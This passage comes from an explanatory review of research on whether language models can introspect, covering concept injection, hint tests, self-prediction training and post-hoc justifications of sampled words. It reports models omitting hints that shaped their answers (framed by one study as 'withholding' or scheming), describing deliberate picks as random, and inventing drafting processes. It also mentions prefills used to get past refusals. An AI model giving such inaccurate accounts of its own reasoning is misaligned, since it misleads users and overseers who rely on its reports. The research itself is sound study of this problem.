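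None of the individual attention heads the Gemma researchers examined had a large effect, but Zou and colleagues found small groups of heads that mattered a great deal when a model had to say which of ten tokens an injection had altered. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the Gemma experiment, the vector was also active at the position where the answer began. Zou and colleagues altered one earlier token, so attention had to carry the information forward. Their task is closer to what a model must do to explain "quince".

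Zou and colleagues tested how their two groups of heads, one for location and one for reporting a change, work together by copying each group's outputs from a run with an injection at a different token. The models named the token that matched the location heads in 38 to 40 per cent of trials, and the token that matched the reporting heads in only 3 to 5 per cent. When the researchers restored the reporting heads to their normal state, the models mostly answered "none", even though the location heads still supplied a location. Information about an altered state can therefore reach the end of the prompt without appearing in the answer.

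The models also reported injections when there were none. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in 63 per cent of trials without an injection, averaged over different sets of labels. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order, it did so in 13 per cent.

### Raised entropy or a bias towards "yes"

The online post *Introspection or entropy?* offers a simpler explanation for such reports. On this view, an injection makes the network less certain of its answers in general, including its default "no", so "yes" becomes more likely, and the vector, still active as the reply continues, then makes the model name the concept. The post calls this second effect "concept leakage".

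To test this, the author injected 50 concepts into each of 14 open models. The measure was the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no":

d = logit(yes) − logit(no)

shift = d with injection − d without injection

score = shift on the detection question − shift on a factual question

A typical factual question was "Is the Earth flat?" If injections affected only the detection question, the score should be clearly positive. It averaged 0.01 across models, which is not significantly different from zero, but individual models ranged from −2.83 to 4.14. The effect therefore isn't general, though some models may still detect injections.

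Across questions, the shift depended mainly on how confident the model had been without an injection. Strong "no" answers moved towards "yes", and strong "yes" answers, to questions such as "Is the Earth round?", tended to move towards "no". A general loss of confidence would produce the second effect, but a simple bias towards "yes" would not. Individual models didn't always follow this pattern. Qwen-14B, for example, became more likely to say there was no injection when there was one.

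Lindsey had already checked that injections didn't make models answer "yes" to unrelated questions. The post objects that this check can miss a change in the logits. The table shows how one shift of 4.4 would affect three questions, if "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers:

| Probability of "yes" before | Logit gap before | Logit gap after | Probability of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
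| 50% | 0 | 4.4 | 98.8% |
| 0.8% | −4.8 | −0.4 | About 40% |
| 0.0001% | −13.8 | −9.4 | 0.008% |

The middle row roughly matches what Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found with the document about introspection. In their control experiment, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. As the last row shows, this small change doesn't rule out an equally large shift in the logits.

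Their other results are harder to explain by a bias towards "yes" or a general loss of confidence. Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, started near 50 per cent and moved by at most 8 points, so the injection didn't push every answer strongly towards "yes". A general loss of confidence would also leave these questions near 50 per cent, but it should have the largest effect where the model starts out most certain. Without the document, the gap started at about −6.2 and moved by only 0.4. With it, the gap started at −4.8 and moved by 4.4. These figures are rough conversions from average probabilities, but they are evidence against the entropy account.

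Some of the controls suggest that part of the effect is a general tendency to accept odd claims. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injections shifted the answers to these by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts by more than they shifted the answers about injection. In the replication on larger models, Qwen under injection agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind in up to 12 to 16 per cent of trials, compared with 30 to 60 per cent "yes" answers to the real detection question.

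The post's second experiment tests whether the answer depends on the injected concept. The author asked about an injected thought of oceans while injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept, such as "masquerades". No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the concepts matched. This is good evidence against concept-specific detection in these models, but it doesn't distinguish loss of confidence from content-agnostic detection, since a model that detects only that something is wrong would also answer the same way in both cases.

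Asking for a location avoids the problem with yes-or-no questions. A general loss of confidence might make a model stop answering "none", but it would not lead the model to the right one of ten tokens, so raised entropy alone can't easily explain Zou and colleagues' results. They also mention earlier work by Hahami and colleagues, who attributed part of the yes-or-no effect to a general shift but found that a harder task with ten sentences still worked.

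The study of Gemma provides different evidence against a simple bias. If a single direction in the activations controlled the answer, a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger a "yes". The researchers took differences between pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, then injected each difference and its opposite. In 23.3 per cent of these pairs, both triggered a report.

Random vectors have also produced few reports, both in the cached design and in the location task. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the content of the injected vector and not merely to a disturbance, which conflicts with the content-agnostic account. But their comparison favors concept vectors, because they kept the 300 concepts that worked best and chose the injection strength to suit concept vectors, but did not screen the random ones. A random vector may also disturb later layers less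 than a concept vector of the same length.

Singh and colleagues tested a different distinction, between injections and matched changes to the input. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise it, models that appeared to detect injections could not reliably tell the two apart. This suggests that the models notice anomalies in general without representing them as changes to their internal states. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal anomaly can still count as introspection if the report depends on the anomaly and isn't a direct translation of it. The disagreement is partly about how to define introspection. Under either definition, a model that can't tell an altered state from unusual text can't reliably identify the cause of what it noticed.

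### What carries over to an ordinary "why?"

A model may detect an injected vector because the vector doesn't fit the text. The states that led to "quince" came from the text and the weights, so they need not look abnormal. A circuit that responds to anomalies could therefore stay inactive even if the cache held complete information about apple's lead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* acknowledges that its findings may not extend to other kinds of introspection.

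Researchers also injected the vectors at layers where the model could most easily use them. Zou and colleagues found that their location task worked best when they added the vector in one of the first four layers, which left almost the whole network to process it. A preference among fruits may form much later. Researchers chose the vectors' strength too, while a natural preference can be weak or spread over many directions.

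Internal states that don't appear in the output can also arise without injection. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. But he measured this from the activations, not from the models' reports, and a model asked later what it had been thinking about could repeat the instruction in its context.

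The evidence on default answers applies more directly to ordinary conversations. If a model asked "Why quince?" replies that it can't know anything about its earlier states, that denial may come from training and not from a check of those states. But getting the model to answer more often would not by itself make its answers accurate. A model that detects an injected concept but can't identify it could guess "apple" after many different injections. Its explanation of "quince" could likewise be fluent but only loosely connected to why the model produced the word.

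## Do explanations of earlier answers follow the actual causes when those causes are changed?

Most answers depend on ordinary causes, such as a detail in the prompt, rather than on a vector that researchers have injected. Researchers can change these causes too. If a model attributes its answer "quince" to the user's mention of autumn, anyone with access to the model can delete the mention, generate new replies and see whether "quince" appears less often.

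### How an intervention test works

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real user's request. Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, for example by claiming it ended at 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. The names had misled the model, so attributing the errors to the arithmetic alone would have missed the main cause.

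The researcher changes one suspected cause, keeps everything else the same and measures the effect on the answer:

effect = P(answer | original prompt) − P(answer | changed prompt)

A good explanation of the original answer should mention a detail that had a large effect on it, and shouldn't rely on one that had almost no effect. A fair test needs both kinds of case, because a model that cited the same detail every time would look accurate if that detail always mattered.

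One new reply rarely shows whether changing a cause affected the answer, since sampling alone can change it. Karvonen and colleagues compared rates over 30 replies. They counted a cause as real if changing it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as unimportant if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. An answer as rare as "quince" would need many more runs, and even then the test could show only what affected its probability, not why sampling picked it.

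In a variant of the test, researchers give the explanation to an observer, who predicts what the model will answer after the change. If the explanation identifies a real cause, the observer's predictions should improve.

### Hints and other causes in the prompt

In hint tests, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues ran influential early tests of this kind in 2023. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises Chen and colleagues' finding that the models' reasoning failed to mention hints that had been critical to their answers.

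Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, tested open reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice competition mathematics. They added cues such as a user's own suggestion, a claim that most people chose a certain option, and solved examples with a misleading pattern. In one illustration, a user writes that everyone chose A. The model works through the problem, concludes that A is correct and never mentions the other people. Every model sometimes failed to mention such influences. Asking the models to skip their reasoning or keep it short made the inconsistencies more common.

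Li and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: A" to questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and asked Qwen3-8B whether removing the hint would change its answer. They chose the questions so that the answer would change in about half the cases. Without special training, the model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time. Since the model was asked directly about the hint's effect, its failures were more than omissions.

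The hint stayed in the context, and later positions could read its keys and values at every layer. A model could easily repeat the hint and still have no direct record of whether it affected the answer. The program discards the attention weights that would show how strongly the answer drew on the hint, and the network may never have computed what it would have answered without it.

### Newer models and explanations that help prediction

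Hint tests are less informative about newer models because simple cues change their answers less often. If a hint has no effect, leaving it out of the explanation is correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether explanations help an observer make predictions. Its 18 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

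In a typical task, a model read a patient's record, judged whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient whose record differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

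If an explanation raised accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the gain would be 30 per cent, or 6 of the 20 points available. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, depending on which model's answers the observers predicted. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

The explanations were least helpful for moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0 per cent, and most helpful for diabetes cases, at 42.8 per cent. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

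Some of these errors come from sampling, which limits what any explanation can achieve. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well an observer would do if it always knew a model's most likely answer. The gain would have been 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, compared with the measured 35.6 per cent, and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9 per cent. Most of the shortfall therefore has other causes.

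These results also cover explanations written before the answer, because the researchers varied the order, which can matter a great deal. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18.4 to 24.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 to 4.5 for explanations written after it.

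Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, so it is more likely to reveal a cause than an explanation written afterward. But it can also help an observer predict the answer by clarifying the passage. Hong and Roth tested this by using one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which model's answers the observer was predicting.

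Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) designed *ALMANACS* to limit this problem. They note that a general calculus lesson could help someone predict a model's answers to calculus questions, even though it contains nothing about the model. They therefore used questions without an objective answer, such as moral dilemmas, and had GPT-4 predict a model's answers with and without explanations of that model's answers to similar questions. On average, the explanations did not improve the predictions. The two models they explained were small and are now old, so the result is mainly a warning about how to design such tests.

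### How a model adds two numbers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the addition example mentioned earlier. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, as taught in school, but its circuits worked differently. Such a report fails the first of Lindsey's criteria, accuracy.

To see how much of the real method the model could have read, suppose a simplified 40-layer network adds 36 and 59 in two ways at once. One part estimates that the sum is in the nineties, and this estimate appears in layer 20. Another part uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5, and this result appears in layer 25. Higher layers then combine the two and make 95 the most likely answer.

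Under the layer rule, later positions can read the estimate from layer 21 upwards and the last digit from layer 26 upwards. If the network combines the two only in layer 40, later positions receive the result only through the token. The cache would then keep some of the partial results, but no direct record of the operations that produced them.

In this example, the model could truthfully report that it had an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5. To describe the whole method, it would have to infer the missing operations or have learned about them some other way. But it was trained on many descriptions of the school method and can repeat one without using the activations from its own calculation. The architecture probably limits how complete a correct answer could be, but it doesn't force the model to give a wrong one.

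A researcher could test such a report by changing the stored last digit from 5 to 6 before the model answers. If the model then answered 96, a grounded explanation should include the stored 6 as a partial result. An explanation based on the school method would more likely include either the correct sum of 6 and 9, which is 15 and contradicts the answer, or an incorrect sum that fits it.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that causes are hard to read from activations. They gave an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. In some runs, the model could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words or label the features in them. None of the tools improved its predictions.

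The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the detail and the behaviour. But where the detail had caused the behaviour, one tool's output included an explicit statement of that link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, or that current tools fail to extract it. A model's own attention heads might do better than these tools, since they developed together with the activations they read.

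### Preferences trained into the weights

For Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, the cause was in the model's weights. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, and the flats differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random numbers between −100 and 100 to set how much each attribute counted. (These preference weights are different from the network's trained weights, which had to adjust to produce the same choices.) If p(i) is the preference weight for attribute i and a(i) is its value in one option, then

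score = p(1) · a(1) + p(2) · a(2) + … + p(5) · a(5)

and the character picks the option with the higher score. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the preference weights themselves.

The training worked. The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the preference weights each model was actually using, and these correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 in GPT-4o and 0.87 in GPT-4o mini. In separate sessions, they showed the models two options and asked how heavily they would weigh each attribute, without letting them state a choice. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 in GPT-4o and 0.50 in GPT-4o mini. Reports from the models before this training had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01.

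Because the preferences were random, a model couldn't guess them from what people usually want. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The context also contained no earlier choices from which the models could infer a pattern, so their reports must have come from changes that training made to the network.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the actual ones. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. When tested on the other half, the models' correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own preferences is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70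 in GPT-4o mini.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Training a model to choose low ceilings might also make it more likely to say that it values low ceilings, even if neither tendency depends on the other. Its choices and reports would then agree without the model examining how it chose. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the choices after training and see whether the reports changed with them.

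### Training models to predict the effect of a change

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Introspective Coupling*. They started from a method that Li and colleagues had used to train Qwen3-8B on the measured effects of removing hints. The model had to predict whether its answer would change and, if so, to what. In Li and colleagues' tests, this training raised the share of fully correct predictions from 8.9 to 83.4 per cent.

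Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the explanation in the training example is that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. After training, the model may answer B either way. If it had only memorised the examples, it would still give that explanation, which would now be wrong.

Guo and colleagues found that the trained model described its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour. When the two called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time in the hint test, 82 per cent for moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63 per cent for decisions to refuse requests. This happened only when the training also discouraged changes in behaviour. Otherwise, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

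They also changed the model's internal states. They took two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changed the answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one question to the other, one layer and token position at a time, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Changes that moved the answer also tended to move the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions and layers. This is good evidence that the answer and explanation share some of their computation. Some correlation is expected anyway, because both depend on reading the same question, and it was 0.53 in the model trained without the restriction.

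The model may succeed by predicting how it would answer without the hint and comparing that with its answer when the hint is there. Its report would then be sensitive to its actual behaviour without relying on a record of an earlier decision, because the model can make the prediction from the question alone.

It is unclear how far this training helps outside narrow tasks. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict the effects of changes to real prompts, and the models also improved on hint tests they had not trained for. But when the researchers trained models to write full explanations, only the larger model became better at attributing its answers to hints. The new explanations helped weak observers predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident but false claims about specific changes.

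### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen's responses to hints. Llama correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint in 58.1 per cent of cases, compared with 83.4 per cent when Qwen made predictions about itself. Qwen was also more accurate than Llama, by 64.0 to 54.1 per cent, at predicting what would happen if researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations.

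In a third task, models had to describe what a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B responds to. A closely related model, Llama-3-8B, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen did worse. Explanations were better when the explaining model's activations were more like Llama-3.1-8B's. Some of the apparent advantage of self-explanation may therefore come from this similarity, and the same may be true in the self-prediction experiments.

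Karvonen and colleagues ran the same comparison on their more varied data and found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The trained Qwen models came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had read only the transcripts, but did not clearly beat it.

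The results may conflict because the tasks differ. In the hint test, the answer is a single letter, and a model can compute the letter it would choose without the hint. Karvonen and colleagues asked about long replies and about how often a behaviour would occur over many runs, which a model can't easily work out while answering yes or no. They also warn that success on hint tests can overstate how well a method works in general. They cite work by Hase and Potts in which one training method improved results by 35 percentage points on a hint test but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

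Mayne and colleagues studied models without special training. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanation was slightly more useful to observers. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models'. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3, at 1.7 points. Across the families, another model's explanation provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit of the model's own.

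Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Models that reason before answering may also gain from access to that reasoning, but the Gemma models in this comparison don't reason first and still had a small advantage. A model might also describe the standards it generally applies to such cases, which would help observers even if the explanation used nothing from the computation behind that answer.

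### No access or no disclosure?

| Study | Cause changed | Could the model read it when explaining? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Hints and social pressure in the prompt | Yes | All the models sometimes left the influence out |
| Li and colleagues, before training | A suggested answer | Yes | Predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, when about half changed |
| Mayne and colleagues | One or two facts in a case | Yes | Explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points |
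| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Steps inside an addition | In part | The model described the school method instead |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Preferences trained into the weights | Not as text, but the weights also compute the report | Correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between reported and actual preferences |
| Guo and colleagues, after training | Activations while the model read a question | Those below the top layer | Effects on answer and explanation had a correlation of 0.89 |

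An explanation that leaves out a real cause can do so for several reasons:

- The cause may no longer be in the context, for instance because the service has removed the model's reasoning. Restoring the text would test this.
- The model may be able to read the cause but have no information about its influence.
- Information about the influence may be available in the cache, but the model may not use it when it writes the explanation.
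- The information may affect the model's computation, but training may have made it unlikely to mention such an influence.
- The model may treat "explain your answer" as a request for arguments that support the answer. A hint about which option to choose isn't one.

Disclosure is the problem only in the last two cases. Yang and colleagues call such omissions "withholding" and count them among "scheming" behaviours, which suggests that the models had the information and held it back. Their transcripts show that a cue changed an answer and that the explanation left it out, but they would look the same if the model had no information about the cue's effect.

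Qwen3-8B became much better at predicting a hint's effect after training. Training didn't change the architecture, so the architecture can't have prevented the model from predicting the effect. But training may have taught the model a new way to work out the effect, so the improvement doesn't prove that the untrained model had the information and failed to disclose it.

A correct explanation may also be a guess. If a prompt includes a professor's opinion and the model adopts it, any reader might guess that the opinion mattered, and the model could make the same guess about itself. The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues avoids this problem by using random preferences, because nobody could have guessed from the prompt that Macbeth preferred low ceilings.

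## Why do explanations of chance outputs read as deliberate choices?

When a model is asked about a word it produced by chance, it often describes a deliberate choice. In its account of writing an elephant poem, Gemini 1.5 Pro claimed to have jotted down words, read the poem aloud, and adjusted it "until it felt right". The model didn't draft in hidden text before replying, so there was no earlier version to adjust. Comșa and Shanahan also published samples from the older Gemini 1.0, and one of them includes the same claim about reading aloud.

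All three published poems open with almost the same two lines, beginning "Gentle giants, gray and grand", but the accounts of how the poems were written differ. One account starts with a list of elephants' characteristics, another with a central image. One describes trying out "massive" and "grand", and another looking for alternatives to "gentle giants". Since the same opening appeared every time, it was probably the most likely one from the start and not the result of revision.

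The second case comes from Lindsey's prefill experiment, in which a concept injection led Claude Opus 4.1 to accept as its own a word it had not written. In one example from Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), the researchers inserted "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting. The model said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after that line, but this can't have been the reason, because the researchers chose the word.

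There are several possible explanations for such accounts, and more than one may be true.

### Imitation of human accounts

A language model learns to continue text written by people. When people explain their own words, they mention aims, drafts and second thoughts, and almost never a random draw. Sarkar notes that people rarely explain behaviour through low-level psychology or neurology. He describes models' explanations as samples from the space of texts "with the shape of justifications".

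If models explain their outputs by imitating people, their explanations should include things only people can do, and they should sound much the same whatever happened in a particular run. The poem accounts fit both predictions. Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature for their other case study partly because people have no equivalent setting, so a model couldn't copy a human report about it.

However, human text also contains coin tosses and random picks, so imitation doesn't always favour stories about intention. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error, in which models describe a deliberate choice as random. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred and, in separate conversations, asked them to choose randomly between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities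 they preferred, even when they had a clock tool that would have let them choose randomly. They mostly described the pick as random, even when the summary of their reasoning showed that they had deliberately taken their favourite.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of social bias in which models had to choose between two options. When two DeepSeek models described their choices as random, they picked the option the researchers were tracking in 65 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the test, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Most models also showed strong preferences when prompted to answer randomly.

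Models can describe a biased pick as random when the user has asked for a random one, and they can describe a chance output as a decision when the user asks for reasons. In both cases, the description fits the user's request better than it fits how the model produced the output.

### A question that asks for a reason

The question "Why did you say quince?" assumes there was a reason, so a model has to reject the question's premise to say there wasn't one. If this wording leads models to describe chance outputs as deliberate choices, a neutral question such as "How did 'quince' end up in your reply?" should produce fewer such explanations, and a question that mentions chance as a possibility should produce fewer still.

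Lindsey asked the models whether the word was an accident, which gave them an alternative to saying they intended it, and they typically said it was an accident. But the words were also badly out of place, so this result can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the word.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, came closer to testing explanations of a chance pick. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten.

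In another condition, the program sampled one option and added it to the conversation. The models' later answers followed that option in about 99 per cent of cases. When asked why they had chosen it, the models also gave explanations for it.

Because the explanations had to begin with "I chose index N because" and the scoring checked only the number, the models had little opportunity to describe the pick as random. The experiment is good evidence that models will produce an explanation for whichever option was picked by chance, but it can't show how often they would describe the pick as a choice if they could answer freely.

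### Making the word fit

Once "quince" is in the context, the model has to continue from it. The model has learned that quinces are fragrant, old-fashioned and in season in autumn. A likely answer to "Why quince?" uses these facts, and the model can produce it without any information about how the word was generated. If this is what happens, the explanation should change with the word even when everything before the word is identical. Shkolnikov's results with the sampled options fit this prediction.

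An explanation that makes the word fit can be convincing without being correct. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Chacón Sartori argues that training on what people find compelling favours the lovely ones.

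In experiments on compiler settings, where the real causes are hard to observe, the models' choices worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In a second task, tuning a machine-learning system, the causes were easier to observe, and the explanations were right more often than the choices worked, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, but they were about why a setting worked, not why the model had picked it. They therefore support the general point about coherence more than the specific one about self-explanation.

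A model can also cite the same facts when it gives opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model answered the same question in opposite ways under two different prompts. Excluding statements about what had decided the answer, the reasoning in these pairs was 96 per cent as similar as in pairs with matching answers. In one example, Claude twice listed the same three facts about Tsutomu Seki (he was a Japanese astronomer, gave his name to a comet and taught guitar) but reached opposite conclusions. Those facts can't explain why it reached one conclusion rather than the other. The prompts differed, so this isn't a pure test of chance, but it shows how little the supporting reasons may depend on the answer.

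A model may also give different reasons when asked again. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked models to name the three features that mattered most to an answer, then repeated the query. In a task about spotting risky prompts, models that could use their own words changed 86 per cent of the entries, though much of this was probably rewording. When they had to choose from a fixed list of eight risk categories, which rules out rewording, 24 per cent of the entries still changed.

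### Taking responsibility for earlier replies

Post-training teaches a model to write as the Assistant, a single speaker who takes responsibility for its earlier statements. This could make the model defend a chance output such as "quince" as its own decision. If so, a model should defend the word less when told that another model wrote it, and the base version should defend it less than the assistant version.

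*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) supports the first prediction for answers to questions, though not for explanations. A model that could see its earlier answer was biased towards keeping it. When the researchers told the model that a different model of similar size had given the answer, the bias largely disappeared. The bias therefore depended on who the model was told had given the answer, and not only on the answer being in the context.

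This label can easily be wrong. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any model can receive another model's conversation history and continue as if it had taken part. A model that treats every earlier reply in its context as its own will also explain choices it never made.

Training can also lead a model to disown text in its own replies. According to Lindsey, people often use prefills to get models to accept requests they would otherwise refuse, and developers train models to resist this. Claude has therefore learned to notice text that is out of character for the Assistant and move away from it. So post-training may teach a model to take responsibility for ordinary replies and disown strange ones.

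### Real reasons that don't settle the choice

Some of the reasons a model gives may be true. If a mention of autumn in the request had raised quince's probability from 1 to 3 per cent, a model that cited the mention would have identified a real influence. But it would be wrong to present that influence as the reason quince came out instead of apple.

Shkolnikov relates this to a distinction drawn by the philosopher Donald Davidson. A reason can make an action look sensible, but it is the reason someone acted only if it caused the action. "Quinces smell wonderful" makes the word look sensible, and an intervention test could show whether the smell had any causal role. Changing the features that models cite should usually alter the word's probability if they mostly report real partial reasons, whereas many of these changes should have no effect if they mostly make the word fit.

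In one of Shkolnikov's control conditions, the prompt included a secret choice, index 8, and a reason for it, that 8 was an even-numbered option. When asked why they had chosen it, the models gave that reason, so they can report a reason that is in the context. But the reason applies to half of the index numbers, so it doesn't explain why the choice was 8 rather than 4.

### Why do models disown some words?

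Without any injection, Claude typically apologised for "bread" instead of defending it, so models don't simply justify whatever is in the context. A general tendency to make words fit, or to take responsibility for them, can't explain this unless something limits when it applies.

Imitation can more easily explain why a model calls a sampled "quince" an accident, because people also describe slips of the tongue. "I meant to say that" and "sorry, that was a slip" both assume that the speaker intended something, and they differ only on whether the word matched it. A model that switches from the first answer to the second is still giving a human explanation, and neither answer describes a random draw from several possible words.

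One hypothesis is that a model describes an unlikely but fitting word as chosen and a bizarre one as an accident. It would give a reason for "quince" because quince is a fruit, and apologize for "bread" because bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting.

Two of Lindsey's published transcripts are consistent with this. In both, the injection led Claude to accept the inserted word and invent an explanation. In one, Claude confidently gave a plausible explanation. In the other, the "bread" transcript, it began to justify the word and then backed away. Lindsey interprets this as the model recognising that its justification was bizarre. But these are two selected examples from a model with altered activations. Words that fit their context also tend to be probable, so a model might be responding to a word's improbability rather than its poor fit. The experiments described here don't separate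 the two, so they don't test the hypothesis.

### A test with quince and mango

A better test would repeat one request, "Name a fruit", and collect replies that say "quince" and replies that say "mango", without any written reasoning. Everything before the fruit is the same in both groups, including the internal states and the four probabilities. The researcher would then ask about the fruit and sort the explanations by whether they claim an intention, mention chance or call the word an accident.

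If the model names quince 3 per cent of the time, getting 200 quinces by sampling would take about 6,700 runs. The researcher can avoid this by typing the fruit into the reply, because the distribution of answers that follow is the same whether the word was sampled or inserted. With 200 explanations for each fruit, a difference of about 10 percentage points would stand out from sampling variation.

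For any particular intention, such as "I wanted something unusual", the measure would be

effect of the word = P(intention claimed | quince) − P(intention claimed | mango)

Suppose a model claims it wanted an unusual fruit in 70 per cent of its explanations of "quince" and 5 per cent of its explanations of "mango". Its intentions beforehand were the same in both groups, so they can't account for the 65-point difference. A weak preference for unusual fruits might have been present in both groups, but then the model reports it mainly when the outcome happens to match. The researcher would also need to separate "quince is unusual", which may be a real partial reason, from "I picked it because it is unusual", which claims that the reason settled the choice.

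Adding two more words would separate fit from probability. The figures for medlar, a rarely eaten fruit, and carburettor are invented for illustration:

| Word in the reply | Model's probability | Does it fit the request? | Expected account if fit decides | Expected account if probability decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | 25% | Yes | Chosen | Chosen |
| Quince | 3% | Yes | Chosen | Chosen, but less often |
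| Medlar | 0.001% | Yes | Chosen | Accident |
| Carburettor | 0.001% | No | Accident | Accident |

"Medlar" is the informative case. A foreign word such as "Quitte" (German for quince) or a misspelling such as "quinse" would test another kind of fit, since both have the right meaning in the wrong form.

Small changes to the setup could then test the other explanations:

- Asking how the word ended up in the reply, instead of why the model chose it, would test the effect of the question.
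- Saying that another model wrote the reply would test the effect of ownership.
- Repeating the test on a base model and its assistant version would test the effect of post-training.

In the fruit test, the user could also ask about the wrong fruit, such as "Why mango?" after the model replied "quince". The model would be relying on the text if it corrected the user, and following the question's assumption if it explained why it chose mango. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) used a similar method with fifteen models. After a model stated which of two responses it preferred, the user thanked it for preferring the other one, while the model's original answer stayed in the context.

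Models that reason in writing before answering would need a separate test, because their reasoning can contain the real cause of the answer or show that there wasn't one. For such cases, Yang and colleagues instructed a judge model to compare the written reasoning with the explanation that followed, and to flag replies where a model had guessed and then presented the answer as the result of careful thought.

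### Do people explain arbitrary picks any better?

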